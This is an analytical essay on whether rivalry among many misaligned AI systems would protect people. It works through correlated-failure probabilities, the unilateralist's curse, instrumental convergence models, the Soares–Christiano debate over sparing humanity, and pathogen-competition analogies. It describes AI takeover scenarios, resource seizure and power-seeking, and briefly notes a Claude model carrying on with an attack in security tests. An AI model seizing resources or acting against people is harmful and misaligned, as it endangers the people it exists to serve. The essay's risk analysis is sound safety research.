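Harms don't need to add up if a single system can cause a catastrophe by itself. Whether any system could do so depends on the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to cause a harm compared with preventing it. Suppose for now that each of N systems could, and that each has the same small chance p of doing so within a year. The chance that a given system doesn't is 1 − p. If the systems act independently, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

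If each system independently has a 0.1% chance (p) of committing a catastrophic act, the chance that at least one of 1,000 systems does so is about 63%. With 100 systems it is just under 10%, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. The chance is about 63% whenever the number of systems is large and equals 1/p, so a billion independent copies, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, would produce the same figure. Nobody has measured p for a catastrophic act, and it might be zero for every system now in use.

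The assumption of independence matters at least as much as the value of p. If 1,000 systems are copies of one design and either all act or all refrain, the chance that any of them acts is 0.1%, the same as for one system. If there are five independent designs with 200 copies each, and all copies of a design behave alike, the chance is 0.5%.

Correlation can also be partial. Suppose one developer made all 1,000 systems, and there is a 10% chance that its training method has a flaw that gives each system a 1% chance of acting. Without the flaw, none will act. Each system's overall chance of acting is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one acts is now about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the method has no flaw.

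These arrangements compare differently if people can deal with a few rogue systems but not with ten at once:

| How the 1,000 systems are related | At least one acts | At least ten act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | About 1 in 10 million |
| A 10% chance of a flaw shared by all | 10% | 5.4% |
| Five designs, all copies of each acting alike | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One design, all copies acting alike | 0.1% | 0.1% |

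In every row, each system has the same 0.1% chance of acting, and the expected number of systems that act is one. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one system will act, but more likely that many will if one does.

The balance-of-power objection relies on differences between AI systems. These differences reduce the risk if a catastrophe requires ten systems to fail, because that many independent systems will almost never fail. They increase the risk if one failure is enough, because each of a thousand different systems adds a separate chance of catastrophe. Anyone who wants varied AI systems for safety therefore has to believe that no single system could cause a catastrophe.

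Real systems are unlikely to be fully independent. Copies of one model can fail in the same way, as they did in Anthropic's security tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that AI agents might also pick up misaligned behaviour from one another, because developers train them to work in teams, where a *subagent* takes assignments from an agent in charge. A subagent that ignored instructions, or tactics its teammates had already found, would usually be less useful, so training should discourage such independence.

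If misalignment can spread through copying, people could face the risks of both independent and similar systems. A thousand systems might be independent enough at first that one of them is likely to misbehave, and similar enough that others then copy it. Copying doesn't change the chance that at least one system misbehaves, because the first has no example to follow, but it makes it much more likely that ten will.

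### The unilateralist's curse

The dangerous systems discussed so far have been indifferent to people, but well-meaning ones might also do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each relies on their own judgement of whether the step would help. If the step would be harmful, one member who mistakenly thinks it would help is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the resulting problem that a larger group is more likely to take the harmful step.

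In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects it to do more good than harm and goes ahead. A real case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

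Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step does harm. Each member estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the probability that this error is at most x. A member wrongly favours a harmful step if the error exceeds −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N members makes this mistake is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One member has a 16% chance of going ahead. With four members, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. This calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If a thousand copies of one AI model all misjudge the same evidence in the same way, the chance that any of them goes ahead is no higher than for one copy.

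Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note an exception in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. If there is a limit to how wrong any member can be, and a step is so harmful that no error within that limit could make it seem worthwhile, nobody will take it, however large the group is. Well-meaning AI systems might disagree about releasing a risky piece of research, for instance, and still all recognise that they shouldn't release a plague.

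The same version also covers members who care only about themselves. They can do harm if they overestimate what they stand to gain, but also if they estimate it correctly, because what is good for them may be bad for everyone else. An AI system that is indifferent to others could therefore cause a disaster without making a mistake.

Well-meaning agents can reduce the danger even if they can't communicate. An agent's decision to take the step makes a difference only if all the others have decided against it, and their refusal is evidence that the step is a bad idea. Each agent should therefore act only if the step looks clearly good. Bostrom and colleagues worked out a case in which the true values and the agents' errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. The best policy was to require an estimated value of at least 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. Agents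 that can communicate have simpler options, such as taking a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety, and they kept the agreement until a conference the following February.

As with the village well, coordination would protect people here. But the paper's advice applies to agents who act out of concern for the common good, and an indifferent AI system doesn't have that reason to follow it.

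*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* challenges the idea that unilateral action is especially harmful. It cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since people who defied the consensus have often been responsible for progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a little more defiance helped. The 2013 version of their paper adds that centuries of successful defiance might amount to a "single bet" on science and invention that happened to pay off, which would make the historical record weaker evidence than the number of successes suggests. The people who defied the consensus were also humans who had to live with the results, so the record is a poor guide to what indifferent AI systems would do.

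The curse also has a reverse form, in which one member can prevent something that needs everyone's participation. The 2013 version gives the example of a criminal cartel that any one of its bosses can destroy by pulling out, so society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. The balance-of-power objection describes this situation. Suppose a harm requires all of ten AI systems, and each independently has a 90% chance of taking part. The chance that all ten take part is 35%, and requiring more systems with the same chance would lower it. If any one of the ten could cause the harm alone, it would be almost certain to happen, and adding more systems would make it even more likely.

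## Harm through indifference and the pursuit of resources

Factory owners can drain a village's spring because their factories need water, even if they have nothing against the villagers. The argument that AI systems could ruin humanity in the same way depends on the claims that systems with very different goals would seek more of the same few resources, and that people can't live without those resources.

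### Why most goals make resources useful

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them, including a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. He lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and adds that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

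The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*, in *The Superintelligent Will*, because he expects agents with very different final goals to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. He also claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a system could become very intelligent without coming to care about people.

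Bostrom thinks even a tiny goal could lead an AI to acquire resources without limit. Suppose an AI has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check again and again that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI would keep going as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that there is no downside. Grace's objection, that few goals are worth the trouble of seizing everything, applies wherever acquiring resources is difficult or dangerous.

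Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies would be an unlikely first source of atoms. The remark is more plausible when applied to soil, rivers and air, which people need and which an indifferent system could also use.

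Bostrom's clearest examples concern what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He warns that the argument may not carry over to agents competing with others of similar power. For example, a latecomer might have no reason to expand if its rivals had already claimed everything worth having. Even then, people would still have lost whatever the rivals had claimed.

### A model of an agent that doesn't care

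*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the argument as a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. A single agent acts on all the regions over a series of steps. It has a stock of resources that it can spend on actions in any region, and some actions yield new resources. Each region receives a score at the end, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest total.

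The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever state the region is in. Suppose people live in such a region. The agent may still have a reason to act there, because the region may offer what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and yields some more. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than it took to build them.

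They prove three theorems about this:

1. If the people's region offers a cheap lunch that doesn't tie up anything the agent needs elsewhere, at least one of the agent's best plans takes it.
2. If the extra resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, *all* its best plans take something from the region.
3. The same can be true of an agent that cares about the region a little. Let u be its best possible score elsewhere without the region's resources, u* its score elsewhere with them, and Δ the most that the state of the region can matter to it. If u* > u + Δ, all its best plans still take something.

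In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, resources only add to what an agent can do, so the agent has no reason to refuse them unless it cares what happens in the region they come from. Their proofs show that the agent takes something, but that could mean putting one solar panel in a desert. They use a toy universe made of 0s and 1s to show an agent taking everything.

In this universe, the agent can burn any 0 or 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently replaces that digit with an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the people's region reads 1, 0, 1, 1 and the agent's region reads 0, 0, 0, 0. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in its own region. If it uses only that region, it has to burn two of the 0s to convert the other two, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the people's entire region instead, it can convert all four of its own 0s,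 and the people are left with X, X, X, X.

Giving the agent some concern for the people's region doesn't necessarily help the people. In the toy universe, an agent that cares about a region wants 1s there too and will convert or burn every 0 it can, so people who liked their region as it was would be no better off.

The example changes if the agent has more room. If its own region contains a million 0s, it can turn half of them into 1s without touching the people's region, for a score of 500,000. Burning the people's four digits as well raises the score to 500,002. An agent that valued leaving the people alone at more than 2 points would do so, giving up about four-millionths of its possible score. Soares and Christiano later disagreed about this situation.

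Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat other agents as part of the environment. They assume that their agent can predict the results of its actions in any region, whether or not other agents live there, and they leave competition between equals to future work. In a multipolar world, however, extra resources can make an agent worse off, because a large stock of fuel gives rivals a reason to attack. And if one agent spares the region where people live, a second, equally indifferent agent can still burn it.

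### Land, water and heat

Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. They are replying to people who expect AI systems to find all the energy they need in space. A system could use both the sunlight in space and the energy on Earth, as long as the energy on Earth was worth more than the resources needed to collect it.

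Their figures also show that burning everything alive on a patch of land yields as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same patch. A system that plans to be around for years would therefore value the sunlit land more than the living things on it.

A few figures allow a rough calculation of how much an AI economy would have to grow before this became a problem. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or an average of about 0.05 terawatts (trillion watts). Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all. Sunlight that delivers ten million joules per square metre a day averages about 116 watts per square metre, so a solar panel that converts a fifth of it supplies about 23 watts per square metre. Evaporating a kilogram of water for cooling carries away about 2.4 million joules. An extra watt of heat per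 square metre of the Earth's surface would eventually warm the climate by roughly 0.8°C.

| Doublings since 2024 | Average power | Land for solar panels | Water evaporated each year, if all cooling works that way | Warming, if the energy comes from reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 TW | 2,000 km² | 0.6 km³ | Negligible |
| 10 | 50 TW | 2 million km² | 600 km³ | 0.1°C |
| 13 | 400 TW | 17 million km² | 5,000 km³ | 0.6°C |
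| 16 | 3,000 TW | 130 million km² | 40,000 km³ | 5°C |

After 13 doublings, the panels would cover about as much land as all the world's crops do today, and the cooling would use more fresh water than people take from nature for all purposes combined. After 16, the panels would need nearly all of Earth's ice-free land. Reactors would need much less land, but their heat would raise global temperatures by about 5°C.

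Systems could cool their machines with seawater, and the Sahara alone could hold about half the panels in the third row. An indifferent system might well start there, since empty, sunny land is cheap. Growth would also have to be much faster than it is today to make this an urgent danger. The agency put recent growth in data-centre electricity use at about 12% a year. At that rate, 13 doublings would take around 80 years. Much faster growth would require machines that build more machines with little human help.

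If that did happen, disaster might soon follow the first signs of trouble. In the second row, most people would notice little except high electricity prices, yet the last row is only six doublings away. None of this depends on how many systems are involved, because a thousand rivals using 0.4 terawatts each need as much land as one system using 400 terawatts.

### What people have done to other species

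The Bramble Cay melomys was a small brown rodent that lived on a single coral island between Australia and Papua New Guinea. Rising seas and storms repeatedly flooded the island, which in ten years lost about 97% of the vegetation the animals used for food and shelter. Researchers searched for the melomys in 2014 and found none. Nobody had hunted it or agreed to get rid of it, and most of the people whose emissions helped raise the sea had never heard of it.

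Human-caused extinction is the closest real-world parallel to the harm that the argument predicts. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that about a million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. It ranked changes in how people use land and sea as the largest cause, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. Of these, only exploitation is aimed at the species themselves. In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List, classed 48,646 of the 172,620 species it had assessed as threatened.

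Some animals are numerous because people find them useful. Livestock make up about 60% of the world's mammals by weight, people 36% and wild mammals 4%, according to a 2018 estimate by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo. But an animal's numbers can fall when people no longer need it. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors spread. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

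People have also saved wild species because they liked them. The green turtle moved from "endangered" to "least concern" on the Red List in 2025, after people spent decades guarding nesting beaches and changing fishing gear. Other species, such as many in the deep sea, have survived because they live where people have had little to gain.

The record of extinctions is less bleak than the number of threatened species suggests. IPBES counted at least 680 vertebrate species that human actions had driven to extinction since the sixteenth century, about one in a hundred. People have long been able to wipe out many other species and haven't. But people are not indifferent to animals, and they need a living biosphere. An AI system might lack both reasons for restraint.

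Some people are more hopeful because species with conflicting interests seldom wipe each other out. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and catch more rodents near the herd. Divers avoid jellyfish, and most people ignore plankton. Greater ability needn't change this, because a technology that makes it easier to destroy a competitor may also make it easier to avoid or work with one. On this view, misaligned AI systems would mostly cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

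The trouble is that people ignored the melomys. Being ignored is safe only for those who don't need what the stronger party is using up. Most pairs of species compete for very little, so a count of all such pairs is bound to look peaceful. Jellyfish are a poor guide to what happens when two parties want the same land. The argument does better on cooperation, since an AI system might need human workers for a long time. ("Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect people" discusses trade and law as reasons to spare people.)

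### What it would cost to spare people

Soares made the case for pessimism in ordinary language in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He assumes a superintelligent AI that is completely indifferent to people, and asks why it wouldn't leave them alone and mine asteroids. His first answer, as in the toy model, is that the AI can use both the asteroids and the biosphere. If it surrounded the sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

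Soares's second answer is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to dismantle humanity than to watch it forever.

In a reply posted underneath, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The main disadvantage of sparing people would be delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a great many people as a by-product. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year, which hardly matters over billions of years.

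Sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources, he argues, that even slight concern for them would be reason enough to do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He doubts anyone could be confident that an AI wouldn't care even that much about the civilisation that made it. But slight dislike would be just as decisive in the other direction, and he puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

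The exchange between Soares and Christiano fits the third theorem exactly. Both agree that an AI with no concern for people (Δ = 0) would take what they have. Christiano argues that u* is barely larger than u, so a very small Δ is enough for the AI to leave people alone. Soares replies that his post is only about complete indifference. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but he expects it to satisfy that interest with an improved copy, much as the agent in the toy universe fills the people's region with 1s. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

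Another participant replied to Soares's point about a second superintelligence, arguing that an advanced AI society could give every living person several superintelligent guards and still use far less than a trillionth of its resources. Yet another participant first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then later lowered it to about 20%. All these numbers, including Christiano's, are guesses that no one in the discussion could check.

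I find Christiano's argument better for the case of a single AI that has already won, but he acknowledges that it is less reassuring if several AIs are still competing. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems, which might have to grow quickly or seize people's resources to win a war. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would soon gain a decisive advantage. Anyone who hopes for a lasting balance among many AIs has to reject that prediction, and then still faces the risk of war between AIs that worries Christiano most.

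### Sparing people during a race

A month's delay is trivial compared with a long future, but it could leave an AI system far behind a rival. Suppose two systems are equally strong and one delays its growth by a month to keep the Earth habitable. In a future that lasts ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion. But if each system's industry doubles in size every year, the system that delayed will be about 6% smaller than its rival from then on. If industry doubles every month, it will be half the size.

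In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith asks whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition with other values. This concerns him even in a future where developers have learned to align AI systems. He worries about rivals that, like locusts, pursue growth and power for their own sake. A system that cares about beauty or about preventing suffering has to devote some of its resources to those goals, while a locust can put everything into growth.

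One reply is an argument Christiano calls strategy-stealing. A system with better values can copy the locust's strategy, grow just as fast, and use the resources for what it cares about once the competition ends. This works if what the system values can wait, as concerts can, but not if it values the survival of eight billion people who need food this week.

Sparing people therefore remains a small sacrifice only if a system can survive falling behind for a while. It could survive if territory is much easier to hold than to take, because the slower system could then keep its territory and the people who live there. It could also survive if the systems agreed to leave the Earth alone. Coordination among AIs would then protect people, as in the example of the village well.

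Rivalry also changes how many AIs need to care about people. If there is only one AI, people are safe as long as it cares about them slightly. With ten, one indifferent system may be enough to use up what people need, so every extra independent system adds to the risk, as it does with catastrophic acts. But if the Earth is worth as little to an AI as Christiano thinks, nine systems that cared could compensate the tenth for staying away, with little loss to themselves. They would have to give up much more during a war.

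### The step from wanting resources to seizing power

All of this assumes that AI systems would pursue resources at people's expense. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown this. He separates three claims that he thinks people conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

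Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, resources would help AI systems with many goals, but to conclude that the systems would harm humanity to get them, one has to show that they would lack such competing concerns or have far too little of them. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it wouldn't destroy humanity for tea.

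Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful kept chopping as fast as it could in new surroundings until it caused deforestation. But he thinks such examples depend on very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a difficult task. In Anthropic's security tests, one Claude model recognised that its target was real and carried on.

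Many people cite mathematical results published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues as proof that AI systems would tend to seek power. The basic idea is to count possible goals. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one where it is switched off and two where it is still running. There are six ways to rank these states. Being switched off comes first in two of them, and a running state comes first in the other four. In that sense, "most" goals favour staying on.

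Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the states. If developers replaced the "off" state with three harmless ones, in which the agent counts white, black or brown sheep for ever, three of the five possible states would be harmless. By the same reasoning, most goals would then favour counting sheep. He calls a larger version of this example Dreamland. If a clever agent would treat counting sheep as equivalent to being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

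He also denies that counting possible goals shows which ones a system is likely to have. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of ranking those options put a crime first. Most people still don't commit one, because their upbringing didn't produce a random ranking, and training doesn't produce random goals in an AI system either.

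This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it mostly doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy model, because they assume that the agent is indifferent to people and work out what follows. Thorstad challenges them to show that anyone would build such an agent. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) is more moderate in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He concludes from his own formal analysis that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may be of limited use for predicting what AI systems will do.

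Thorstad's third claim requires agents that each go far enough to disempower humanity, but the argument that no bloc is needed does not require such agents. Each of the thousand systems using 0.4 terawatts might want only a larger business, just as the people whose emissions helped to flood Bramble Cay were not seeking power over the rodents there. Thorstad's point about competing concerns still applies to these systems. A system that gave even modest weight to people's welfare would have a reason to use less once it saw how much the systems used in total, but its own cut would free up only a thousandth of the land, which its rivals could then take.

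## The comparison with competing pathogens

Pathogens that infect the same person can't make agreements. They compete for the same cells and nutrients, and some poison each other, but the person may still die. The comparison is used to argue that misaligned AI systems could likewise ruin humanity while ignoring or fighting each other.

The weaker version of the comparison is that rivals can destroy something they all use without any agreement between them. One clear case from biology is enough to establish this, and it bears on whether coordination is *necessary*. The stronger version is that rivalry makes infections more harmful than they would otherwise be. If the same were true of AI systems, the balance of power between them would endanger people rather than protect them, but this version needs much better evidence.

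In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates and exploits mammals without any intelligence. It adds that because people and AI systems share resources, an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. The rabies example involves one pathogen and no rivals, and the three researchers are mainly concerned with whether AI systems will evolve out of human control, not with whether they would need allies. The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, finds hope in the same part of biology, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

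### Epidemics in people

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 40 to 50 million people. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (Brundage and Shanks, 2008) argues that most of them died of bacterial pneumonia that set in after the flu, although many experts have assumed that the virus killed most of them directly. Influenza damages the lining of the airways, which normally helps keep bacteria out of the lungs. The bacteria that got in were common, such as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which many healthy people carry in their noses and throats.

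*Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* reports that fewer than 3% of infected people died in most places, and that most deaths came more than a week after the first symptoms. *Time from Illness Onset to Death, 1918 Influenza and Pneumococcal Pneumonia* (Klugman, Astley and Lipsitch, 2009) reports a median of ten days from onset to death among soldiers, which fits the course of untreated pneumococcal pneumonia. According to *Secondary Bacterial Infections Associated with Influenza Pandemics*, bacterial pneumonia may have been present in up to 95% of deaths. At Camp Devens, an American army base, a quarter of the troops had influenza within a month, and 17% of those developed pneumonia. An army doctor there, whose letter appears in *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War*, reported about 100 deaths a day and suspected "a new mixed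 infection".

The virus and the bacteria had no agreement. Bacteria grow in a damaged lung regardless of what caused the damage, so this isn't coordination by the test of the two keys. But it is also a poor example of competition, because the virus helped the bacteria and the two mostly needed different things. The nearest AI equivalent would be a system that disables a safeguard for its own reasons and so exposes people to other, previously harmless systems.

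In the Americas after 1492, diseases arrived one after another. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. Epidemics of a haemorrhagic fever followed in 1545 and 1576. The Aztecs' descendants called the fever *cocoliztli*, and its cause is still in dispute. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuña-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people, the epidemic of 1545 another 5 to 15 million, and that of 1576 a further 2 to 2.5 million. *Earth System Impacts of the European Arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population of the Americas as a whole was about 60 million before European contact and had fallen by roughly 90% by 1600.

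The total death toll can be that large even if no single disease comes close to exterminating the population. If each of five epidemics kills 37% of the people still alive, only about 10% of the original population is left after the fifth. People who survived smallpox also had no immunity to measles, so a community's defences against one disease did little against the next.

These numbers are much less certain than those for 1918, since nobody counted the population before the Europeans came. War, enslavement, forced labour and hunger also killed many people directly and left others too weak to survive an infection. ("Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect people" discusses the rivalry between the colonial powers.) But the epidemics do support the modest version of the comparison, because the smallpox virus and whatever caused *cocoliztli* emptied the same towns without any common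 plan.

### Frank's model of rival strains

Neither history shows that competition made the pathogens worse. Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect that it might, and one of the simplest treatments is the biologist Steven Frank's *Kin Selection and Virulence in the Evolution of Protocells and Parasites* (1994).

Suppose several strains of a pathogen share a host. Let z, a number between 0 and 1, be how heavily one strain exploits the host, and let Z be the average for all the pathogens in that host. The strain's fitness, meaning its success in leaving descendants, is

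w = (z/Z)(1 − Z).

The first part is the strain's exploitation of the host relative to the average, so a strain that takes more than its neighbours gets a larger share of what the host provides. The second part is how much the host can still provide, which falls as total exploitation rises.

If two strains both exploit the host at 0.1, each has a fitness of 0.9. If a mutation then raises one of them to 0.3, the average rises to 0.2, the mutant's fitness rises to 1.2, and its neighbour's drops to 0.4. The mutant spreads even though the host is worse off.

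To find where this ends, let r be the relatedness of the pathogens in a host, which here means the chance that one picked at random belongs to the same strain as oneself. When a strain raises z by a small amount, Z rises by r times that amount. Since w can also be written as z/Z − z, the strain's fitness changes at the rate

1/Z − rz/Z² − 1.

A level of exploitation is stable if no strain can gain by moving away from it. That happens when the rate is zero and all the strains behave alike, so that z = Z. The equation becomes (1 − r)/Z − 1 = 0, so the stable level is 1 − r.

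With a single strain, r is 1 and the stable level is 0. This can't be literally true of a real pathogen, which has to exploit its host somewhat to spread, but it shows that a strain with the host to itself gains nothing by rushing to exploit it. With two equally common, unrelated strains, r is 1/2 and so is the stable level. With ten, r is 1/10 and the level is 0.9, which leaves the host with a tenth of its capacity and each strain with a fitness of only 0.1. All ten would do better if they all held back, but the other nine would outcompete any strain that held back alone.

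The pattern resembles that of the village aquifer, where more rivals also left less water. The pumping systems in that example calculated their profits, but Frank's model requires no foresight or intelligence, because strains that take more leave more descendants.

In Frank's model, hosts are never fully exploited, because 1 − r stays below 1 however many strains there are. By contrast, *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* describes a model in which competition can destroy the hosts. Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves within an organism's genome, usually with some harm to the organism. In simulations where each transposon copied only itself and its copying rate could evolve, faster copiers repeatedly displaced slower ones until the whole host population and its transposons went extinct.

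The pathogen model's prediction that high relatedness (r) leads to restraint depends on natural selection having already removed the designs that ruin their hosts. Copies of one AI model would have an r close to 1, because they behave alike and would raise or lower their exploitation together. Without that selection, however, a thousand identical copies could just as well all take everything.

### What happens in mice and caterpillars

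De Roode, Pansini and colleagues (2005) tested the theory in *Virulence and Competitive Ability in Genetically Diverse Malaria Infections*. They infected laboratory mice with more and less harmful strains of *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a rodent malaria parasite, and used genetic tests to count each strain in mixed infections. The more harmful a strain was, the better it did against its competitors and the larger its share of the parasites that reached mosquitoes, which carry malaria to the next host. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, a review of experiments on the same parasite, reports that harmful strains suppress milder ones or even drive them out during the acute phase of the illness.

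The results for different species of parasite are starker. *Intra-host dynamics of mixed species malaria parasite infections in mice and mosquitoes* reports that no mouse died of *P. yoelii* alone or of *P. vinckei* alone, while *P. chabaudi* alone killed 40%. Every mouse infected with *P. yoelii* and either of the other species died. *P. yoelii* grew less well in these mixed infections than by itself, but the other species lasted longer and reached higher numbers, and the mice could not clear the infection. These results count against the expectation that rivalry protects the host, because the mice died even though the other species suppressed *P. yoelii*.

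However, competition can make a mixed infection more harmful now without making harmful strains more common in future. *Within-host Competition Does Not Select for Virulence in Malaria Parasites* reports this pattern in *P. yoelii*. Two mild strains together made mice sicker than either did alone, as did a mild strain with a moderately harmful one, but competition did not favour the more harmful strains. The evolutionary part of the theory therefore fits one rodent malaria but not its close relative *P. yoelii*.

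Rivalry can also help the host. Many bacteria make toxins called bacteriocins, which kill closely related strains without harming the bacteria that make them. *Interference Competition and Parasite Virulence* (Massey, Buckling and ffrench-Constant, 2004) describes an experiment in which caterpillars were given mixed infections of insect-killing bacteria. The infections were less virulent when the competing strains could kill one another. This resembles rival systems wrecking each other's pumps, and it supports the balance-of-power objection as directly as the dying mice count against it.

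Some infections are more dangerous to the host when the pathogens cooperate. Iron is scarce inside an animal's body, and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gets it by releasing molecules that capture iron for any bacterium nearby to use. Mutants that don't make these molecules can use the ones their neighbours release. *Cooperation and Virulence in Acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infections* (Harrison, Browning and colleagues, 2006) found that these mutants made infections in caterpillars less virulent. *Quorum Sensing and the Social Evolution of Bacterial Virulence* (Rumbaugh, Diggle and colleagues, 2009) found a similar result in mice, using mutants that did not respond to the chemical signals the bacteria use to coordinate their attack.

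Whether competing pathogens harm a host less than cooperating ones therefore depends on how they cause the harm. Competing parasites do more damage when each gains by using up the host faster, and less when they put their effort into killing one another. If the damage depends on something that many of them must produce together, such as the iron-gathering molecules, a breakdown in cooperation helps the host.

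We can expect the same differences among AI systems. Drawing down a city's electricity supply resembles the first malaria experiments, while a weapons programme that needed a million systems to share their work would resemble the iron case. Anyone who cites only the malaria mice, or only the caterpillars, is assuming which kind of harm AI systems would do.

### How far AI systems resemble pathogens

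Unlike a pathogen, an AI system might foresee that its host will die, and could slow down in time. But foresight alone isn't much protection, since the rivals at the aquifer had it and still drained the well. An agreement would help, and AI systems, unlike pathogens, may be able to make one. They might use that ability to share a resource sparingly or to combine against people. Pathogens are therefore evidence about what happens without coordination, but not about how likely AI systems are to coordinate.

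Hosts have immune systems shaped by hundreds of millions of years of infection, which also complicate the experiments. *CD4+T cells do not mediate within-host competition between genetically diverse malaria parasites* (Barclay, Råberg and colleagues, 2008) explains that in *P. chabaudi*, one strain suppresses another partly through the host, whose immune response to the first strain also hits the second. So part of what looks like strains suppressing each other is the host defending itself. Something similar could happen with AI if misconduct by one system led a government to restrict all of them.

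People have inherited no defence against AI systems, but they have an advantage over a mouse fighting an infection, because they build the systems they might have to fight. Developers can test a system before release, decide how many copies to run and keep control of the machines it runs on. A fair comparison would include a host that designs its own parasites. That makes the danger look smaller, at least while developers understand what they have designed.

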